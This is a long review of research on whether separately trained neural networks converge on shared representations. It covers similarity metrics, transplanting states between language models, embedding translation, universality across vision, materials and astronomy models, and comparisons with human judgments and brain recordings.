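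The researchers used one successful predictor, based on a small DINOv2 network, as a reference and tracked how much its neighbours overlapped with those of the other predictors. Over ten passes through the data, predictors based on two vision networks with very different training, SigLIP and MAE, moved closer to the reference on most tasks. SigLIP learns by matching images to text, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images.

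The predictors could have inherited their similarity from the vision networks, so the researchers also measured the overlap between the vision networks. It was usually higher than the overlap between the predictors after one pass, so early training had reduced the inherited similarity. The overlap between predictors then often rose again by the tenth pass, generally without the predictors becoming more like their own vision networks. This is decent evidence that learning the same dynamics can itself create agreement.

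The one clear exception was the predictor based on ResNet, an older convolutional network, which stayed far from the reference throughout. It was also worse on most tasks, which could explain the difference. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors based on the three larger DINOv2 networks (72–74%), which were among the most similar to the reference. Success at a task therefore did not guarantee a shared representation. Longer training did not steadily increase agreement. The study covers only one type of world model.

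### Agreement image by image

An average over 1,024 images can hide large differences between images. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured agreement for each image separately. They rotated the representations of four large vision models to fit one another as closely as possible, then calculated how far each model's vector for an image lay from the average of the four models' vectors.

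Vision and language models also agreed more on images where the vision models agreed with each other. For some vision models, including DINOv2, the score for agreement with language models was up to twice as high on these images as on randomly chosen images or those with the most disagreement. Removing the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the score for every pair of models, and removing the quarter with the least disagreement lowered it. Disagreement among three of the vision models correlated modestly (0.21 to 0.43) with the fourth's distance from their average.

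This result fits the idea that some parts of the world have a natural summary and others don't, but there are more ordinary explanations. The images the models agree on could be clear photographs of common objects with straightforward captions. Two of the four vision models had also learned from captions, which could have made them agree on images that are easy to describe. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the images have in common.

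### Use and concepts

Similarity scores compare how networks arrange their vectors, but a network may not use everything in its arrangement. Suppose the brightness of an image accounts for 90% of the variation in a layer of each of two classifiers, and neither classifier's later layers use it. CKA between the two layers would be about 0.99 even if the layers shared nothing that affected the classifiers' answers. To find out whether networks use what they share, researchers have to intervene, for example by passing one network's internal states to another.

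A low score can also mislead, because if one network stored the same information as another in a scrambled form, their neighbours could be completely different. The fall in overlap among millions of images is therefore evidence that vision and language models encode fine detail differently, but it does not show that either kind of model lacks the information.

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap cannot show that the shared structure consists of concepts. Rotating a network's representations changes neither score, so neither can distinguish a network with separate directions for the width and age of a face from one whose directions mix the two. The scores therefore cannot show whether abstractions are discrete. Two networks can both represent a dog as closer to a wolf than to a bus without either having anything that corresponds to "animal".

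## Experiments that put one network's representations into another

Researchers test whether networks can use what they share by taking a representation from one network and putting it into another partway through a calculation. If the output changes as expected from that representation, the second network can use it.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that one network can use another's representations. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from the hidden states (the vectors that a layer holds for each token) of a 160-million-parameter language model to those of a 410-million-parameter one. The mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, where 1 means the same direction. But when they replaced the larger model's states at one layer with the mapped ones, its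 accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy to only 0.8%. Accuracy stayed at 8.8% when they put the model's own states back in by the same procedure, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. The larger model was already poor at these questions, so the result may not carry over to better models.

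### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. A researcher joins the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B and trains only a connecting layer between them. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the originals, B's later layers can use A's representations once the connecting layer has converted them.

The weakness is that a flexible connecting layer can perform part of the task itself, so *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) restricts the method to simple connecting layers. Even these can mislead. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy, although layers so far apart should hold quite different representations. They suspect that the connecting layer was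 producing inputs that happened to give the right answers but differed from what the second classifier's layers normally receive. One check, described in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to stitch from an untrained network and see how much the connecting layer can learn on its own.

### Moving "France" from one model to another

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, used a much more rigid map and trained no connecting layer at all. Their test relies on a common account of how language models recall facts. Early and middle layers build up a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it like a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. The experiment moves the key from one model to another:

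1. Give the recipient model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin".
2. Take the donor model's hidden state at the word "France".
3. Subtract the donor's average state, rotate the result, multiply it by one fixed number, and add the recipient's average state.
4. Put this vector in place of the recipient's state at "Germany", and let the recipient's later layers run as usual.

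The transfer succeeds if the recipient now answers "Paris". A direct formula gives the rotation and the fixed number from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall. Cheng and colleagues tested the map on subjects not used to fit it. In all, they used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

In the median pair, the recipient gave the donor's answer 41% of the time, with a range of 34% to 46%. For comparison, the recipient's own state for "France" produced "Paris" only 55% of the time, probably because the later words in the prompt had already picked up information about Germany in earlier layers. Depending on the pair, the donor's state worked 60% to 93% as often as the recipient's own. Controls such as random rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

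The highest rate, 46%, was between models from different families, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect does not depend on one company's training recipe.

Using a rigid map mostly avoids the objection to stitching. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it cannot separate two countries that the donor confuses or compute an answer by itself. Two more flexible maps, ridge regression (which can also stretch and squash directions) and a small trained network, each beat the rotation in one pair and lost to it in 11.

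This does not prove that the true relation is a rotation, because an unrestricted linear map between vectors of 4,096 entries has almost 17 million parameters, and 5,000 examples may be too few to fit them well. Still, the result is stronger than the linear identifiability theorem implies, since that theorem also allows stretching.

Cheng and colleagues report three further results:

- **Chains.** Rotating a state from model A to model B and then on to model C retained a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. If each rotation had depended on quirks of one pair, errors should have built up along the chain.
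- **Compression.** A rotation that used only the 256 main directions of variation in each model retained a median of 74%. Much of what the models share for this task therefore lies in a small part of their representations.
- **Forgotten facts.** The donor's state recovered 18% of the facts that a recipient stored but failed to recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the model builds a poor key, even though the answer is in its weights. This assumes that the transplanted state does not carry the answer itself.

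Together, these results are the best evidence so far that separately trained language models encode some information in similar ways and can use each other's encoding.

### Models trained on different languages

Large language models are trained on much of the same text, which could explain why their states are interchangeable. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models, each trained on only one language. English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English training text. They fitted a rotation between the models' states on about 4,000 sentences and their translations. They then used the rotation on a different task, putting the English model's states at the name of one country into, for example, the German model's prompt about another country.

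The donor's answer became more likely in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 76–98% using the recipient's own states and 50% by chance. English states without the rotation did worse than chance, perhaps because they pointed the recipient in a consistently wrong direction.

This is an easier test than the one in *Plato's Key*. Zhou and colleagues say the swap flips the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in the probability of the donor's answer, even if the model would still output a different one. They also replaced states across a range of layers, not just one. The result makes copied sentences an unlikely explanation, though texts in different languages still describe many of the same things.

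In the same experiment, an unrestricted linear map came closer to the target vectors on new sentences than the rotation did, with a mean squared error of 0.44 against 0.69. But the rotation picked out the correct translation more often (89% against 81%). So the two models' representations differ by more than a rotation, although the rotation keeps the angles that identify a sentence.

### Translation without matched examples

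Fitting all these maps required matched examples, such as both models' states for "France". If two networks arrange their representations similarly enough, researchers should be able to find the map from the arrangement alone, much as someone could line up two unlabelled charts of the same coastline.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector (an embedding) that search engines can compare with others. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages. It trains a translator to meet several goals at once:

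- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Passages that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues took a new passage, translated its embedding from one model, and checked whether the nearest embedding in the other model belonged to the same passage. The figures below cover pairs of models built on different base networks. (Some models built on the same base were so alike that they needed no translation.)

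| Test material | Candidates | Correct passage nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Training-like passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The successes are far above chance, since a random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries. But the method fails when the material is too unfamiliar, such as medical records, or when one of the models is too different, such as CLIP, which also learned from images. It also needs a lot of data. In one pair, accuracy fell from 92% to 1% when the method had 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, although 50,000 were enough for 81%.

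Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues repeated it 15 times on a pair of unrelated models, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The figures in the table come from the best of several runs. Some of these failures probably had more to do with the training method than with the embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes a simpler method that uses linear maps.

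Jha and colleagues conclude that a strong version of the Platonic representation hypothesis holds in practice. In this version, networks with the same objective and the same kind of data share a structure that researchers can find without matched examples. Their results support this for ordinary English text. But both models' training embeddings came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, so the two sets of vectors covered the same mix of topics. It is less clear what would happen if one set came from encyclopedia articles and the other from court records.

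### Blind matching of images and words

Schnaus and his co-authors tried something similar between vision and language in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025). For each class, such as cats or trucks, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several descriptions. They then hid which averages belonged together, leaving only the distances between classes within each model as clues for matching them.

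Suppose the vision model puts "cat" close to "dog" and far from "truck", with "dog" slightly nearer to "truck" than "cat" is. If the distances in the language model follow the same pattern, only one of the six ways to match the three classes between the models makes the two sets of distances agree. With ten classes there are about 3.6 million ways, and a computer can still find the one where the distances agree best.

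Most of the vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best, DINOv2, got 80% of the classes right on one set of ten and 100% on another, each time with one particular language model. The researchers also built an image classifier without using labelled images. It grouped similar images, matched the groups to words, and classified up to 51% of images correctly.

Matching fails for several reasons:

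- **Different relations.** Some classes relate to the others differently in images and in text. Abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech" may barely appear in images at all.
- **Symmetry.** If "cat" and "dog" were equally far from everything else, swapping them would change nothing, so distances alone could not tell them apart.
- **Computing time.** The time needed grows with about the fifth power of the number of classes, so twice as many classes take about 32 times as long. The method could guarantee the best match only up to about 40 classes.

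The larger tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because for sets of more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues first used the correct pairing to choose classes whose distances from each other were similar in the vision and language models. Matching was then accurate for some sets of up to about 40 classes. This shows that the models arrange some fairly large sets of concepts alike, but not that they would do so for 40 classes chosen at random.

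Some of the agreement does not require learning. Raw pixel values and untrained vision networks also showed a little, possibly because photographs of related things tend to have similar colours, such as green backgrounds behind animals. This agreement was much weaker than for trained networks, but it makes better-than-chance agreement a weak test of whether networks have learned the same concepts.

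Balestriero and LeCun report a newer test without matched pairs, using a set of 100 classes. Their text network's top five guesses included the correct class 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for language models of up to 8 billion parameters and 5% by chance. The network's training text included machine-written captions, which probably helped.

Unlike *Plato's Key*, blind matching never puts one network's states into another. It shows that the two networks' representations are arranged distinctively enough to identify many items, but it doesn't show that a language model could use a vision model's representation of a cat.

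### Has the Platonic hypothesis been validated?

Two days after *Plato's Key* came out, the AI researcher Andrew Trask argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026) that AI companies spend billions of dollars making nearly the same AI, and that 99.99% of the neurons from a new training run already exist in earlier ones. If so, companies could reuse old neurons and use their computing power to make new ones. Capabilities would jump, then level off as AIs ran out of new concepts to learn. Trask compares a self-improving AI to an oil rig that gets better at drilling but has only a finite amount of oil to extract. On this view, the worst fears about self-improving AI would be mistaken.

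The networks share something closer to an arrangement of concepts than a set of matching neurons. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that even two networks with the same design and task, but different random starting weights, differ by what looks like a random rotation. A rotation mixes neurons, so the experiments do not show that the networks have the same neurons.

The 99.99% figure does not come from *Plato's Key* either. More than half of the swaps failed, and apart from the test on forgotten facts, Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could already recall. That was a sensible way to test whether the models encode the same knowledge alike, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge one model has that another lacks. The swap also moved only a pointer to a fact, and the recipient had to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights, which is much easier than transferring a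 skill.

The experiments also covered only factual recall in language models, which train on overlapping text. They did not test reasoning, planning or values, and Zhang and Xin's failed transfer weakly suggests that multi-step reasoning may be harder to move. Trask also says that networks trained on images end up with the same neurons as those trained on text, but the evidence for this claim is much weaker.

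Trask has better grounds for expecting the results to help interpretability. If researchers can locate a concept in one model and carry it into another with a simple map, they may not have to start again with every new model, which would be useful even at a success rate of 41%.

The argument about self-improvement would fail even if every current network had exactly the same concepts. Students who learned from the same textbook may agree on everything in it, but their agreement doesn't show that there is nothing left to discover. A finite supply of concepts could still be enormous, and knowing that it is finite doesn't tell us how much of it is left. Ability also depends on what a system does with its concepts. A chess grandmaster can easily beat a beginner who knows the same rules.

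## What causes the similarity: a shared world, shared data or shared training

Separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways, and some can use each other's representations. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this happens because there are only a few good ways to summarize the world. But most of these networks also learned from overlapping collections of photographs and text that people made. Engineers built them from similar parts and trained them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. If shared data or shared training explains the similarity, we can infer much less from it about an AI system with different data or a different design.

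The three explanations predict different things when one factor changes and the others stay fixed:

| What changes | If the world is the cause | If shared data are the cause | If shared training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, objective or optimizer | Similarity stays | Similarity stays | Similarity falls |
| The way the data record the same things | Similarity stays | Similarity falls | Similarity stays |
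| The objects and laws behind the data | Similarity falls | Similarity falls | Similarity stays |

The second row assumes that both records contain the relevant information. All three explanations can be partly true. They all predict that the similarity will remain if only the random starting weights change.

### A study of 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded each model's activity in the layer just before the output. The analysis had four steps:

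1. For each model, calculate how similar every two photographs are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Find 50 dimensions that reproduce these similarities. Each photograph gets a score of zero or more on every dimension. Multiplying two photographs' scores on each dimension and adding up the products gives approximately their similarity.
3. Pair each dimension with one from another model, using the pairing that gives the best overall match. Repeat this for every other model.
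4. Average each dimension's matches and correct for chance. The result is its universality score, which is near 0 for a dimension that recurs no more than chance would predict and near 1 for one that recurs in every model.

For example, animals might score high on one dimension and tools near zero. Because scores cannot be negative, the dimensions cannot be freely rotated into mixtures of one another. The method can therefore compare individual dimensions, unlike overall similarity scores.

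The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically matched at about 0.84, which is the practical ceiling. Untrained networks scored close to 0, so architecture alone does not produce the shared dimensions.

Most of the recurring dimensions concerned kinds of object. Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. But dimensions that rarely recurred contributed about as much to a model's similarities as those that often did, so a large part of each model's arrangement is specific to that model.

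Mahner and colleagues then averaged the 50 scores to get one number per model, and looked for features of the models that predicted it. Accuracy on ImageNet did not (a correlation of −0.04), and neither did size (0.08). They also found no significant effect of architecture or the amount of training data in comparisons that kept other factors roughly constant. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, and suggest that the recurring dimensions reflect the visual world itself. These dimensions also predicted monkey brain activity and human judgments better than other dimensions.

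### How much the null result can rule out

Some of the comparisons were too small to rule out large effects. Among 64 models trained to classify the same images, architecture could have explained between 0% and 29% of the variation in universality. In a comparison of three training objectives, the objective explained an estimated 38% of the variation, but with only nine models this result was not statistically significant.

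Two comparisons did find differences. One used 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality, which was highest for object and scene classification. In the other, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. That comparison had only four models, but it suggests that very narrow data can reduce universality. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, changing only the training pairs roughly doubled a text network's agreement with a vision model, which is further evidence that the objective matters.

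A more basic limitation is that a factor shared by all the models could make them alike without explaining why some have higher scores than others. Nearly all these models learned by gradient descent from photographs that people took and selected. If people tend to photograph one recognizable object at a time, that habit could lead every model to learn object dimensions without producing any of the correlations in the study. The test photographs also show everyday objects, sorted into categories that people name. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks humans find useful, and that scenes with little human relevance remain to be tested.

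The null result is therefore decent evidence that the recurring dimensions do not depend on one architecture, but weak evidence against the idea that they come from shared data.

### Identical training, different solutions

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied tasks from group theory that were simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what a network had learned. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or shuffles, in which doing one after another always gives the same result as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The networks received two operations and had to predict the result of combining them.

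Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. A network can represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. A turn of 150 degrees per hour works equally well. It puts 7 at 330 degrees and 8 at 120, and their sum is again a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is also the position of 3 with this turn.

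Other groups need larger matrices in place of dials, but the method is the same. The network turns each of the two operations into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and scores every possible answer by how well it matches the product. Chughtai and colleagues examined networks of two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this method.

The networks used different systems of matrices, much as two clock-adding networks could use different dials. *Natural Abstractions* notes that this happened even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. In 50 runs on shuffles of five items, the networks most often learned two systems, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied with the random starting weights. Training did not simply select the best solution, since the networks tended to learn one system over another of the same size that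 would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

Two clock-adding networks with different dials contain the same information, because either dial determines the hour. But no linear map converts positions on one dial into positions on the other, since the two are uncorrelated across the 12 hours. This is consistent with the theorem on linear identifiability, which applies only to models that assign the same probabilities to all answers, including wrong ones. These networks assign different probabilities to wrong answers because the dials place different hours next to each other. When the answer is 3, the closest wrong answers are 2 and 4 on the first dial and 8 and 10 on the second.

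The experiment supports the claim that learners find the same information, but counts against the claim that they encode it similarly. When several encodings work about equally well, neither the task, the data nor the training procedure determines which one a network learns. However, group operations are unusually symmetric, and most real-world subjects probably allow fewer interchangeable solutions. Chughtai and colleagues also did not test large models on practical tasks.

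### The same picture from differently organized networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) changed the training procedure but kept the output the same. They used images from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Users picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the weights and wiring of the chosen networks to produce the next set.

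One of the resulting pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so they could display any neuron's behaviour as an image and compare the two networks in full.

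The evolved network was symmetric from its early layers onwards, and some of its neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull became symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones.

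To test whether the trained network has the same features in rotated form, Kumar and colleagues looked at its activity along its main directions of variation. They still found little order. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one divides up the activity. This still altered the evolved skull in meaningful ways, but not the trained one. These results are fairly good evidence against the idea that the features are the same but rotated, at least for these networks.

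These results show that networks that behave identically can be organized differently inside, and that the way a network develops can greatly affect this organization. They do not show that two networks trained by gradient descent differ from each other. The evolved networks also had an unusual advantage, because people had selected their ancestors for generations. A network that draws one fixed picture is never tested on new cases, so little in its training favours learning symmetry as a general rule.

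In a follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. When they kept an evolved network's wiring and retrained only its weights, some symmetric features appeared. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not work. The network also needed the right number of layers for the picture, and training never fully recovered the evolved solution. These results contradict the idea that gradient descent always produces disorder, and they add to the evidence that a network's design affects its internal organization.

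*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines its consequences for forgetting. Both papers rely on Picbreeder, so they are not independent evidence that the contrast occurs elsewhere.

### The argument from human-made data

Photographs, text and code all record the world at a human scale. People photograph what interests them, usually from about eye level, and write about what matters to them. Networks that learn from these records could agree because they have learned the same human habits of attention. Koepke and colleagues draw a related comparison with animals, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists largely of differences in temperature, and a bat's consists of echoes.

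A defender of convergence can reply that this problem arises only with narrow data. Two networks trained on different small collections may disagree because neither collection covers enough of the world, and they should grow more alike as their data cover more of it. (The Hierarchical Feature Model makes a similar prediction about how often combinations of features occur.) On this view, adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures should increase the agreement.

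The counterargument is that people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them. The strongest form of this argument can't be tested, because every dataset a researcher could use would count as human-made. The weaker claim that agreement comes from human habits of attention can be tested. If it is true, agreement should shrink for data that depend less on those habits, or when different instruments record the same objects.

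### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Some took molecules as strings of text, some took the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others took protein sequences or structures. The string models' representations were more similar to those of the atomic-position models than vision models' representations were to language models' in the original work on the Platonic representation hypothesis. The similarity between protein-sequence and protein-structure models was almost twice that of the most similar string and atomic-position pairs for small molecules, although some of the protein models had trained on both kinds of data.

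This is good evidence that similarity does not require photographs or ordinary language. But for the small, stable molecules in this test, a molecule's string and its atomic positions contain much the same information, even though they look very different.

Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model. Shared data could explain part of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that the most accurate model was partly trained on. Other models trained on OMat24 therefore had an advantage on the test and had also learned from some of the same examples as the most accurate model. But shared data cannot easily explain why the trend also appeared among models of different sizes within the same family.

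On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules, yet their representations contained very similar information. They had apparently all lost the same important details. Networks can therefore be similar because they miss the same details, so similarity is evidence of a good summary only if the networks also predict well.

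Edamadaka and colleagues describe current materials models as limited by their data. Their results support all three explanations to some extent, but they support shared data most strongly for familiar inputs and shared architecture most strongly for unfamiliar ones. Many of these models also learned to predict energies that came from approximate quantum calculations, so human theory influenced their training data.

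### Galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomers can observe the same object with different instruments. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 families of models on galaxies observed by several telescopes. Larger models generally contained more information about physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass. Models with more of this information also agreed more about which galaxies were most alike, even when one model used images and the other used spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Agreement about how the whole set of galaxies was arranged by similarity did not follow the same pattern.

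Most of these models had trained on everyday images and never on galaxies. The study therefore shows that their representations carry over to a new subject, but it does not show that learners with separate, non-human data converge.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. They gave 36 models observations of the same objects from different instruments. In all 139 comparisons, neighbours agreed more than expected by chance in at least one part of the network, though larger models did not agree more. The researchers then trained a linear predictor of redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance) on a model's representations of images from one telescope, and applied it to the same model's representations of images from another.

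On images from the original telescope, the predictor explained about half of the variation in redshift. On images from the other telescope, it always did worse than guessing the average, typically with about 2.4 times the squared error. The same model had put similar galaxies near each other in both sets of images, but the direction that indicated redshift in one set did not indicate it in the other.

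This was a strict test because Duraphe and colleagues allowed no adjustment for the new telescope. Without one, a predictor can fail badly even if the second telescope only shifts all the representations by a fixed amount. The result shows that the instrument can affect an encoding even when the network and the galaxies stay the same, but it does not show that translation would be difficult. The agreement about neighbours remained after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so most of it came from something else.

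*Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combined the representations of 22 models into one. The combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of how well it captured galaxies' properties and shapes, and it improved as the mix of architectures became more varied. If the models had fully converged, adding another would have added almost no information. Some of the gain could come from averaging out noise, but the benefit of variety suggests that different architectures keep somewhat different information.

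Two models can agree without either having learned the underlying science, as *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) points out for weather models. A convergence test on scientific data therefore needs to check physical predictions as well as similarity.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The best test would use simulated worlds, because researchers could change the laws, the recording method and the learner separately. The world-model experiments did not vary the predictors' basic design or test whether changing only the laws would change the concepts. A fuller test could have four steps:

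1. Build two worlds of moving balls that look alike. In one, a ball's size determines how it moves after a collision, and its colour has no effect. In the other, colour determines the motion and size has no effect.
2. Record each world in two ways. One record consists of video clips that people choose because they look interesting. The other consists of readings from randomly placed sensors that detect the size, colour and position of passing balls.
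3. Train two very different kinds of learner on each record, such as a transformer trained by gradient descent and a network produced by evolutionary search. Train each combination five times from different random starting points, for 40 networks in all.
4. Give every network the same new scenes, in the format it learned from. Measure similarity with a correction for chance, and test whether one network can use another's states after a simple translation.

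Among the 40 networks, 80 pairs would differ only in their random starting points. The agreement within these pairs would be the baseline, and judging by the group experiments, it could be well below perfect. Another 100 pairs would differ only in their world, 100 only in their record and 100 only in their kind of learner.

If the world is the main cause, changing the record or the learner should barely reduce similarity. Networks from the first world should group balls mainly by size, and those from the second mainly by colour. If shared data matter most, similarity should drop most when switching between the human-selected clips and the random sensors. If shared training matters most, it should drop most when the kind of learner changes. The most likely result is that changing the world, the record or the learner each reduces similarity somewhat, and the sizes of the drops would show how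 much each factor matters in these worlds.

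## Whether the shared concepts are human ones

Networks could agree with one another and still differ from people. Mahner and colleagues note that vision networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Suppose every network recognized elephants by their wrinkled grey skin, while people recognized them by their outline. The networks would agree with each other and with people on ordinary photographs, but only the people would call a glass statue of an elephant an elephant.

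Researchers compare networks with people mainly by collecting judgments of how similar things are or by testing how well a network's internal activity predicts brain recordings.

### Picking the odd one out

In the most common similarity test, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, perhaps because both are man-made.

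With enough choices, researchers can work out which features people use. A standard method gives each object scores on several dimensions and calculates similarity from them, as Mahner and colleagues did in their analysis. The chance that a person picks a pair as most similar is proportional to the exponential of the pair's similarity. Suppose the scores for "man-made" and "colourful" are 1 and 0.2 for the suit, 1.2 and 0.5 for the car, and 0 and 1.5 for the flamingo. The method predicts that people will reject the flamingo 51% of the time, the suit 30% and the car 19%. A program adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the real choices.

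The largest collection has 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects. Du and colleagues gave the same kind of test to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and derived 66 dimensions from each model's answers (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 2024). According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the dimensions were easy to interpret ("animal-related" was one) and closely matched the human ones. They also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

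In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models with the human data. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects, of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated and rescaled that space to fit the human one as closely as possible.

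The best predictor of agreement with people was instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models agreed more (a correlation of 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other properties. Agreement also rose with scores on a broad reasoning test (0.74), but GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tried, agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, an old and simple method that gives each word one fixed vector, did notably well. Much of how people arrange objects therefore seems to be learnable from patterns in human text, without a powerful model of the world.

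Testing models in words can mislead, because instruction tuning might improve a model's test answers without changing its concepts, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may be able to predict people's answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) avoids this by using a language model's internal vectors. For each set of three concepts, it treats the two with the closest vectors as the matching pair, then compares the results with more than 450,000 human choices. The vectors differed from human judgments on dimensions that depend on sight. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar limit across about 4,442 words. Language models can learn from text that roses are pleasant, but they are worse at capturing what people know through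 their senses and movements.

Some human categories are also hard to learn by looking at the world. Monkeys can generalize many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that they fail on rules that culture defines. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. This is decent evidence that quite different learners can acquire some categories, but not others, without language.

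### Predicting brain activity

The usual brain test has three steps:

1. Present the same sentences, sounds or pictures to a person in a scanner and to a network.
2. For each place in the brain, find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the recorded signal.
3. Repeat the prediction for new material. The correlation between the predicted and the actual signal is the brain score.

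López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI recordings, which track blood flow in the brain. They reasoned that if networks and brains both approach one shared model of reality, better networks should predict brain activity more accurately. They concluded that the evidence generally supports this, though not uniformly.

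The results on size conflict. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But a larger network also has more numbers to include in the weighted sum, and even random numbers can raise the score a little. When Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions. This suggests that most of a language model's resemblance to the brain in this test comes early in training, and that most later gains in ability add little to it.

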